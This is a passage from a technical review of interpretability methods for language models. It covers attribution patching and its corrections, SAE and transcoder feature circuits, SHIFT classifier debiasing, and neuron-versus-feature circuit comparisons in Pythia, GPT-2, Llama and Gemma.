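Another option is to correct for curvature. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

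$$\widehat{\Delta} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

$\delta$ is the change in activation $a$, and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric. A second backward pass computes the product $H\delta$ directly, so the program never has to build $H$. The whole calculation takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. If the correction is about as large as the original estimate, the original is probably unreliable.

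In the attention example, a single correction raises the estimated fall from 0.03 to about 0.21, still far below 0.995. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide large changes into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested ordinary model components and left the extra curvature from an SAE's encoder to future work. That curvature shouldn't change a single node's effect in Marks and colleagues' set-up, because the edit changes the feature's activation directly, without rerunning the encoder that produced it.

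Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign across prompts. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. They used a few exact measurements to estimate the typical error and corrected the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B neurons, this lowered the error on single prompts by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates. Their tasks included IOI and subject-verb agreement, but they didn't test the method on SAE features.

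### Task effect and total change in Pythia-410M

A test with SAE features shows the limits of what attribution patching can predict. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used a TopK SAE with 32 active features per token at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. Picozzi selected 71 features on one set of texts and tested them on another, where 57 were active, giving 303 combinations of feature and context. For each combination, Picozzi set the feature to zero and measured the actual change in the output.

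The task score was a signed combination over certain tokens. The experiment used the first set of texts to choose these tokens and their signs. It also measured the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and the share of the total change in probability that fell on the chosen tokens.

| Result of the ablation | Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect on the task score | Attribution patching | 0.987 |
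| Size of the effect on the task score | Squared task effect per unit of Fisher cost | 0.525 |
| Share of the change on the chosen tokens | Attribution patching | 0.506 |
| Share of the change on the chosen tokens | Squared task effect per unit of Fisher cost | 0.935 |
| Overall change in output (KL divergence) | Fisher cost | 0.997 |
| Overall change in output (KL divergence) | Feature's activation | 0.896 |

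The Fisher cost is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta h^\top G\,\Delta h$$

The vector $\Delta h$ is the change in the activation, and $G$ measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in each direction. A second-order estimate is necessary because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the unmodified model. Doubling $\Delta h$ quadruples the predicted KL divergence. The feature's activation also predicted the KL divergence fairly well, since zeroing a more active feature makes $\Delta h$ larger.

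Attribution patching ranked the features' effects on the task almost perfectly. Its correlation with the share of change was 0.506, but a feature can contribute a lot to a task while also affecting many other things, so this doesn't mean the method estimated contribution poorly. Researchers who want a feature that is both important and specific need to measure the two properties separately.

The rank correlation of 0.987 is strong evidence for using gradients to rank features at this layer, but it would be the same if every estimate were half its true size. Layer 12 is halfway through the model, so the test provides little evidence about the early layers where Marks and colleagues found problems. The score also didn't measure performance on a task such as IOI, which has a specific right and wrong answer.

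### From feature effects to circuits

Marks and colleagues average each node's estimated effect over the prompts, then build a circuit from the nodes whose average is larger in absolute value than a chosen threshold. A feature that raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest would therefore average to zero and be left out of the circuit. Kramár and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute values, but they lose the sign of the effect.

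They estimate how much an earlier node $u$ affects the metric through a later node $d$ by multiplying the change in $u$, the slope of $d$ with respect to $u$, and the slope of the metric with respect to $d$. If raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5, and raising $d$ by 1 raises the metric by 2, then a patch that raises $u$ by 3 should raise the metric by 3 through this connection. For connections between residual streams in successive layers, they subtract the effects of paths through the attention and MLP nodes in between to avoid counting the same effect twice.

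#### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit assembled from separate estimates may not work as a group, so Marks and colleagues test it by intervention. They set every node outside circuit $C$ to its average at that token position and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the average metric with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is that of the model with all nodes averaged. If these are 2.5, 4 and 1, faithfulness is $1.5 / 3 = 0.5$. The ideal is 1.

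The completeness test reverses the intervention by setting the circuit's nodes to their average values and leaving the others intact. The ideal score is 0, meaning that nothing outside the circuit can do the task. The backup example shows why both tests are useful. A circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable features can still be faithful, because that feature is enough, but it isn't complete, because the other feature can do the same job when the circuit's nodes are averaged. A circuit selected by attribution patching might leave out both, since each has a slope of zero.

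Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement. With neurons as the nodes, the same method needed about 1,500 to explain half of the performance, although work from 2026 has challenged this neuron baseline. Setting a few nodes of the feature circuits to their average values was enough to eliminate the model's performance, even with all the error terms left in place, while the same result required hundreds of neurons.

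The scores come from prompts that the researchers hadn't used to build the circuits. They cover only layer 2 onward, because many features in earlier layers respond to specific words that may not appear in the new prompts. The scores therefore don't test the selection of nodes in the first two layers, which include some of the places where first-order estimates were least reliable.

#### The role of the error terms

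Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing 100 nodes with 1,500 neurons isn't quite fair, because a neuron is a single number, while an error term in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that can carry many kinds of information. They therefore also tested the feature circuits without error nodes.

Removing the SAE error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing only the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This fits the quality of the SAEs, since replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss the most. Each attention or MLP output is also only one of many terms added together in the residual stream, so an error in one leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

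Some of the agreement behaviour therefore depends on information that no feature represents, so the readable features can't account for all of it. This doesn't undermine the estimate for an individual feature, because that estimate keeps the error term in place.

#### Agreement across a relative clause

To examine a circuit in detail, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 for prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like". A node had to change the odds between the two verbs by about 10% on average to be included. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes.

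Some features in the circuit for agreement across a relative clause detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and later ones promote verbs of the matching form. Other features respond to "that" at the start of the clause. Attention carries the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where the model has to predict the verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with this one, so Pythia-70M seems to treat the two structures in much the same way. The circuits for the other two structures overlap less with the relative clause circuit.

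The 86-node circuit that the researchers could inspect by hand has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of that performance. Faithfulness may rise steeply just beyond 86 nodes, or this structure may need more nodes than the average across all four structures.

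The method also works on single texts without a partner prompt, using zero as the replacement. Marks and colleagues grouped passages from the Pile on which Pythia-70M predicted the next token confidently, and built circuits for thousands of these groups. In one group, the model continues numbered lists, such as by predicting "4" after "Chapter 1 ... Chapter 2 ... Chapter 3 ... Chapter". This looked like one skill, but the circuit combines two mechanisms, with some features retrieving the number that followed the same word before and others promoting the next number. The researchers consider evaluating these automatically generated circuits an important open problem.

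### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) uses the estimates to change how a classifier makes its decisions. A person inspects the features that contribute to the classifier's output, decides which ones should be irrelevant, and sets those to zero. The method tests whether readable features with large estimated effects also have the effects their meanings suggest.

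Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using their biographies. Its inputs were activations from the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, averaged over the text. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so the classifier could do equally well by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

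They used the ambiguous training data to compute a circuit of 67 features for the classifier. They judged 55 of these features irrelevant to profession and ablated them. One of the ablated features fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that fires on "RN" and "nurse".

This step required interpretable features. In a separate rating exercise, machine-learning researchers gave the 30 features with the largest effects on the classifier an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the top neurons. The SHIFT researchers gave up on a neuron version of the method because they couldn't tell which neurons to remove.

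| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
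| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender measures how well the classifier's answer predicts the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The worst group is the combination of profession and gender on which the classifier is least accurate. The concept bottleneck is an alternative method that classifies a text by its similarity to a fixed list of words such as "hospital" and "university".

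SHIFT raised accuracy on profession by 26.6 percentage points and brought accuracy on gender close to chance. Retraining the classifier on the same ambiguous data improved its performance further, almost to the level of a classifier trained on balanced data. General damage to the model can't easily explain these results, because it would probably reduce accuracy on profession too. The results support the claim that the 55 ablated features jointly carried gender information, but they don't measure how much each feature contributed.

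The comparison with neurons is also flawed because the researchers replaced neurons with their averages but set features to zero. The two rows for features don't have this problem. The 55 features chosen with balanced data were those with the greatest effect on predicting gender. Removing them gave the same accuracy on profession as SHIFT, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. A large effect on predicting gender may therefore be a poor reason to remove a feature, perhaps because some of those features also help identify the profession.

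## Comparing features with neurons on the agreement task

Marks and colleagues found that a circuit for the agreement task needed about 100 features or 1,500 neurons. This was a strong argument for training dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reran the benchmark on a larger model and found that neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits. They also changed which activations counted as neurons and how each neuron's effect was estimated.

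### Neurons before the output projection

An MLP's hidden layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and an output matrix then projects the result back into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the projected output as neurons, whereas they use the hidden neurons. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which they use in their main tests, has 14,336 hidden neurons and 4,096 output coordinates per layer.

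The nonlinearity makes the hidden neurons natural units, because rotating the hidden layer would change what the model computes. The output coordinates, however, are arbitrary axes of the residual stream.

For example, suppose a hidden neuron fires on plural subjects and has output weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in a four-dimensional residual stream. When it fires at strength 2, it adds 1 to every coordinate. If later layers read along the same direction, each coordinate carries a quarter of the signal, so a circuit needs four output coordinates to capture the signal from one neuron. In a real model, the signal can be spread over thousands of coordinates.

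With effects estimated by integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The hidden neurons' scores were more extreme, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The hidden-neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

### How RelP estimates effects

Relevance patching (RelP) closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, whose name for it they adopted. It has the same form as attribution patching:

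$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \rho_i\,\big(v_i^{\text{patch}} - v_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation of a neuron or feature. The slope $\rho_i$ comes from a simplified version of the model that holds certain nonlinear parts fixed at their values on the current prompt. Only the backward pass uses this simplified version.

| Operation | Normal calculation | Treatment in the backward pass |
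|---|---|---|
| Linear map | $Wx$ | No change |
| Normalisation | $x_i / r(x)$, where $r(x)$ measures the size of $x$ | Hold $r(x)$ constant |
| SiLU, Llama's activation function | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | Hold $\sigma(x)$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$, a weighted sum of values | Hold the attention weights $A_{qk}$ constant |
| Gate | $a \cdot b$, both computed from the same input | Halve the gradient |

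Freezing makes the first four operations linear, so their slopes are constant between the original value and the replacement. Averaging the slopes at ten points would give the same result as computing them once, so RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten in the integrated-gradients runs.

Freezing the sigmoid in SiLU can make RelP more accurate than attribution patching. At an input of −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is about zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts that changing the input to 0 will have no effect, but the output rises by 0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at 0.218 and correctly predicts a rise of $0.218 \times 1.28 = 0.28$. If the input instead changes to 1, the output rises by 1.01. RelP predicts 0.50, which is closer than attribution patching's estimate of zero but only about half the true change.

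The gate rule halves the gradient through Llama's MLPs to prevent double counting. These MLPs multiply two projections of the same input. If the projections are $2x$ and $3x$ and $x$ is 1, their product is 6. Setting $x$ to zero therefore removes 6, but the slope of $6x^2$ at $x = 1$ is 12, so multiplying the slope by the change would give an effect of 12. Halving the gradient gives 6. Without this rule, an estimated effect would double each time its path went through one of these MLPs. GPT-2 and Pythia don't need the rule because their MLPs have no such gates.

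Freezing the attention weights makes the estimate ignore any effect a unit has by changing where a head attends. For example, an IOI feature that acted only by turning the name movers' attention away from "John" would get a score of zero. Jafari and colleagues didn't freeze the attention weights in their experiments, but Arora and colleagues did. Ignoring these effects may matter less for agreement, where attention has to carry the subject's number to the position before the verb.

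Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts that swap the two names. The table gives their correlations with exact patching, in that order.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
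| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was much more accurate for MLP outputs in the small models and made little difference for attention outputs. Its estimates were considerably worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The correlations are for whole activation vectors, so they don't show how accurate RelP is for a single feature or neuron.

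### The results on Llama and Gemma

Arora and colleagues scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts for each of the four agreement structures and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. For each test, they kept the highest-scoring units, set the rest to their average values, and ran the real model without any frozen parts. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

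With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP slightly improved the circuits made from MLP-output SAEs but not those made from residual-stream SAEs. Part of the features' earlier advantage over neurons therefore came from the scoring method.

The choice of neurons probably mattered more than the scoring method. Jafari and colleagues had already used RelP on three of the agreement structures in Pythia-70M, following Marks and colleagues' set-up. RelP made the neuron circuits more faithful, but features kept about the same advantage over neurons that Marks and colleagues had found.

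The comparison on Llama favours the SAEs in one respect, since their circuits could again count a whole error term as one node.

However, the 200 neurons aren't everything the model needs for the task, because each test ablates only one kind of unit. The attention layers keep running while the researchers ablate MLP neurons. Marks and colleagues' circuits had to account for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream together, so 200 neurons in Llama can't be compared directly with 100 features in Pythia.

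The results on the Gemma models were similar. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of hidden neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues say the neurons approach the performance of SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features in that model, and are competitive with a 16,000-feature SAE in Gemma-2-9B. This is a little weaker than their claim that the gap between neurons and SAEs closed in Llama. The larger SAEs in Gemma-2-2B didn't give noticeably smaller circuits than the smaller ones.

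Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public benchmark for methods that find circuits. These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs. The score is

$$\int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk$$

where $F(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's connections. A score of 0 is ideal. On Llama 3.1, RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as ordinary attribution patching, while two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16. All four methods scored 0.01 on IOI.

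The main text calls RelP the best method on the benchmark, but these figures show a tie, even with the best RelP variant the researchers tried. RelP's advantage for individual neurons therefore doesn't seem to extend to connections between larger components.

### What this means for Pythia-70M

None of these experiments tested hidden neurons in Pythia-70M, so they don't directly overturn Marks and colleagues' comparison in that model. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100 times as many parameters, and its gated MLPs may make a difference. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating lets a model represent more features while keeping its neurons sparse. If so, circuits of Pythia-70M's ungated neurons might need to be larger.

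The SAEs also differ in width. Marks and colleagues' dictionaries had 64 times as many features as Pythia-70M's residual stream has dimensions, compared with eight times for the Llama SAEs. The Gemma results suggest that width has little effect on circuit size, but they come from other models and a narrower range of widths.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit of 18 MLP neurons for a syntactic task in Pythia-1B, a larger Pythia model. RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, and both methods ranked all 18 circuit neurons in the top 35. Small neuron circuits therefore don't require gated MLPs, at least for some tasks. The agreement between the rankings also suggests that the choice of method matters less for the most important neurons.

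### Choosing between neurons and features

Neurons have practical advantages over sparse autoencoder features. They need no extra training, leave no error term, and exist at every stage of the model's own training. A neuron's measured contribution also doesn't depend on an autoencoder's size, sparsity penalty or random initialization.

Single neurons can also have large, interpretable effects. Arora and colleagues gave a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found a neuron in layer 23 that is active before the names of state capitals. Rescaling its activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

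But the neurons in a small circuit may still have other functions. The agreement test measures only performance on agreement, so it doesn't penalize neurons that also serve unrelated tasks. For example, one neuron in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages.

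Neurons can also be harder to name. Many can take negative values, so they need two descriptions each. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes the positive and negative sides separately, and its researchers had to collect example texts themselves because Neuronpedia doesn't host MLP neurons. Automatic descriptions can also miss a neuron's role in the task. Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose negative side fires on plural subjects in English, but whose automatic description mentions only objects or concepts. They consider circuits of this size too large for people to interpret easily, and developed *ADAG* (2026) to describe them automatically.

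*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks that reproduce an MLP's output from its input. On an automated test, the texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature. Neurons did noticeably worse when the test included weaker activations.

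Transcoder features were also better at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether that unit activated most strongly on it. This was true for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

Many transcoder features are near copies of neurons. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these copies made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all feature activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from another random start and found that, in most of their settings, most of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons. A feature's measured contribution is therefore less likely to be an accident of training if the feature matches a neuron. The feature's contribution can still differ from the neuron's, because a copy typically fires only about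 a third as often as its neuron, and zeroing the feature leaves the neuron's other activations in place.

Features have another advantage for tasks like IOI, because dictionaries also cover attention outputs and the residual stream. A search restricted to MLP neurons would miss the repeated-name features that Kissane and colleagues found in attention outputs.

### Training models with sparse weights

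A third option is to train a model whose own neurons form small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss on general code.

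Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They also can't directly show how an existing model such as GPT-2 small does a task. The OpenAI researchers have begun training sparse models to match the activations of existing ones, but their results are preliminary.

A February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that the circuits are smaller. But the extraction method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, even though the full model had no reason to have learned it. The task was to follow a clause about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when".

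In a comment on the replication, another researcher suspected that recent work on neurons might have a similar problem, but hadn't checked. In a large model, a search can find sets of nodes whose removal has effects that cancel out, so the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Arora and colleagues' method is less prone to this because it scores each neuron separately instead of searching for the best-performing set.

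## Tracing how features feed one another in GPT-2 small

A feature that contributes to an answer fires because of earlier features, so its contribution can be traced back to them. One way is to ablate the earlier features and measure how much the later feature's activation falls. Another is to write the later feature's input as a sum with one term for each earlier feature. This method needs no interventions, but the sum is exact only when parts of the model are held fixed.

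### Ablating one layer and measuring the next

Cunningham and colleagues traced a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that fires inside parentheses and promotes closing parentheses. They found its highest activation $M$ in their data and sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was between $M/2$ and $M$. They then ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and ranked the features by how much the closing-parenthesis feature's activation fell. They repeated this for the top-ranked features to build a tree of features running back through the layers.

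Many features in the tree have similar meanings and directions from layer to layer. A strong link between two such features may only reflect the residual stream carrying the signal forward, rather than any new computation.

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to single prompts. GPT-2 small gives the closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3% after "Copyright (C". The experimenter zeroed each feature in each layer separately, kept the largest effects on the next layer's features, and joined them into paths. Four groups emerged: one for being inside parentheses, two for words that begin with "C", and one for acronyms.

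The experimenter then ablated each whole path on a new prompt that matched the path's apparent meaning. As a control, the experimenter ablated feature 0 in each of the same layers.

| Path | New prompt | Predicted token | Normal probability | Fall without the path | Fall without the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with | ) | 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
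| C-words, first path | According to a new report from C | NET | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |
| C-words, second path | According to a new report from C | NET | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.9 points |
| Acronyms | Foreign Direct Investment (F | DI | 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |

The parentheses and acronym paths pass this test clearly. The C-word paths don't, because arbitrary features lowered "NET" just as much. However, the first C-word path lowered another continuation, "iti", by 10.4 points, compared with 1.9 for its controls, so it may have some specific effect.

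None of the paths fully accounts for the prediction. When the experimenter ablated every feature outside the graph, the output became meaningless.

### Splitting a feature's input into a sum

Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a dot product plus a bias, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products. Kissane and colleagues use this to split the input of an attention feature exactly, which they call direct feature attribution. Their SAEs read the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer side by side, so the input to feature $i$ is

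$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = b_i + \sum_h w_{i,h} \cdot z_h, \qquad z_h = \sum_s A_{h,s}\, v_{h,s}$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $w_{i,h}$ is the part of the feature's encoder direction applied to that output. The head's output is the sum, over source tokens $s$, of each token's value vector $v_{h,s}$ multiplied by its attention weight $A_{h,s}$. The feature's input therefore splits by head, by source token, or by both.

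The recursive version continues tracing back through earlier layers. With the normalisation held fixed, each value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its source token. An SAE splits that stream into features, and the input to each feature splits into the outputs of earlier layers. The outputs of earlier attention layers split into features, and the procedure repeats.

One of their examples is the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". An attention feature in layer 10 fires on the last token, and its input divides among the source tokens as follows:

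| Start marker | So | Dave | is | a | really | good | friend | isn | 't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The terms add up to 0.56 before the bias, and "is" contributes 0.52, far more than "Dave". One residual-stream feature at "is" gets part of its input from a layer 2 attention feature that fires on tokens after "Dave". Kissane and colleagues conclude that the model passes information about "Dave" through "is" to the end of the sentence.

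The same example shows two limits of the method. At "is", the largest single term is the error term (0.13), while the largest feature contributes 0.07. The residual-stream feature that was traced further got its largest input from the layer 5 MLP (3.14, against 2.61 from the layer 2 attention output), and the method can't trace contributions back through an MLP.

### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

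An MLP's output can't be split into a sum of separate contributions from each earlier feature, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one therefore depends on everything else that reaches the same neurons. A gradient gives the strength of this link on one prompt, but the strength can differ on another.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with a later feature that fires when an earlier feature for Polish surnames fires. Patching on one prompt can't show whether English surnames would also trigger the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always trigger it.

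Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. Its training loss is that of a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, except that the target is the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A transcoder still has a nonlinearity, but it acts on each feature separately. If feature $i$ in one layer fires at strength $f_i$, its direct contribution to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

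$$f_i \,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of the later one. Only $f_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the two transcoders, apart from the rescaling by the model's normalisation.

Suppose the later feature has encoder direction $(1, 0)$. Feature A has decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and fires at 5, while feature B has decoder direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and fires at 2.5.

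| Source | Calculation | Contribution to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Feature B | 2.5 × (−0.8) | −2.0 |
| Error term | | 0.5 |
| Encoder bias | | −0.5 |
| Total | | 1.0 |

The later feature's activation is 1, and feature A contributes 3, or 300% of it. Zeroing A would lower the total to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the later feature would fall by 1 rather than 3. A feature's exact share of another feature's input can therefore differ from the effect of ablating it.

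#### What the fixed weights reveal

Because part of the formula doesn't depend on the prompt, researchers can partly interpret a feature without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, keeping the tokens hidden. They multiplied the encoder directions of early features by the model's token embeddings to find which tokens would activate those features most directly. The results pointed to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that the layer 8 feature fires on semicolons in citations, and the examples that activated it most strongly, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed the guess.

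They also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. They ranked the layer 10 transcoder features by how much their activations varied across 100 such prompts, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. When they kept fewer than 24, the features preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the model's scores for all two-digit numbers about equally. So a feature whose activation varies a lot across a task's prompts can still make the answers worse.

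Transcoders, which replace the MLPs, matched or beat SAEs trained on MLP outputs in the trade-off between sparsity and loss on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, so the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage.

### Circuits in GPT-2 small

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the attention outputs, each with 24,576 features. This makes every link between active features linear when the attention weights are held fixed.

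#### Brackets and repeated text

A feature in the layer 1 attention output fires inside square brackets. Ge and colleagues split its activation on the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4" into contributions from earlier features. An opening-bracket feature from the layer 0 MLP contributed 104.1% of the activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". The last figure is high because "3" follows a closing bracket, whose feature lowers the activation, as feature B does in the example above. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head.

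Another feature continues repeated text. In a passage that contains "WebM" twice, it fires on the second "Web" and promotes "M". One feature for the token "M", at the first "M" in the passage, supplied 35.0% of this feature's activation, and seven similar ones supplied another 33.0%. Most of this came through an induction head in layer 5.

#### Hierarchical attribution

A whole prompt has far too many links to inspect, so Ge and colleagues developed hierarchical attribution to select the important ones. It scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output. It discards features below a threshold during the backward pass, whereas the usual method discards them afterwards. An earlier feature's score therefore excludes any effect that runs through a discarded feature.

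For example, suppose an earlier feature adds 0.3 to the answer's logit through feature V and 0.3 through feature W. V scores 0.4 in total, W scores 2, and the threshold for keeping a feature is 0.5. The usual method gives the earlier feature 0.6 and keeps it. Hierarchical attribution removes V first, which leaves the earlier feature with 0.3, so it removes that feature too.

Across 20 IOI prompts and 30 thresholds, circuits chosen this way recovered more of the logit than same-sized circuits chosen the usual way. But the published algorithm compares the signed score with a positive threshold, so it also discards every feature that reduces the output. For example, it would drop the closing-bracket feature. The remaining terms could then add up to more than the real activation.

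Ge and colleagues score a circuit by adding up the terms that reach the output, without ablating anything. They regard this as an advantage because backup components can't distort the score. But the score doesn't measure what would happen if the features were removed. For example, the name movers can have large terms in the sum even though removing them barely lowers the logit difference.

#### Two routes to "Mary"

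The IOI circuits involve the same kinds of attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified, but the features differ between the two word orders.

In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", "Mary" activates a feature for a name that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature, which detects that "and" came after the first "John". This induction feature then activates a feature at the final "to" that makes the name mover heads attend to the name after "and", which is "Mary".

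When "Mary" comes first, that route would lead to the wrong name. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for the first mention of a seemingly important person or object. The second "John" activates a different induction feature, for a name that came second in an "A and B" pair. The name movers then attend to the important first mention.

This agrees with the ablations by Kissane and colleagues, who found separate features for repeated names that had come before "and" and for those that had come after it. The agreement is useful because each group trained its own dictionaries and the two used different methods. Ge and colleagues traced only one example of each word order, though, and didn't test the routes by intervening on the features. Their appendix also lists several features that do the same job in both circuits, such as the "John" and "Mary" features, although they describe the circuits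 as made of completely different features.

### What the exact sums leave out

#### How the model chooses where to attend

Like Arora and colleagues' version of RelP, the sums treat attention weights as fixed, so they explain what information a head moved but not why it attended to the token that information came from. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The paper's method traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

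Attention scores can also be split up, but into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. Kissane and colleagues did this for the score between the final "to" and the second name in IOI prompts. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variation in the scores over 100 prompts, while all pairs involving an error term explained about 15%. The same kinds of "and" features appeared, raising attention to the second name when it was "Mary" and lowering it when it was "John". So on one word order, the circuit works partly by promoting the right name, not only by suppressing the wrong one.

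#### Errors and the replacement model

Ge and colleagues remove all error terms before they search for a circuit. Their transcoders explain between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so the removed error isn't negligible.

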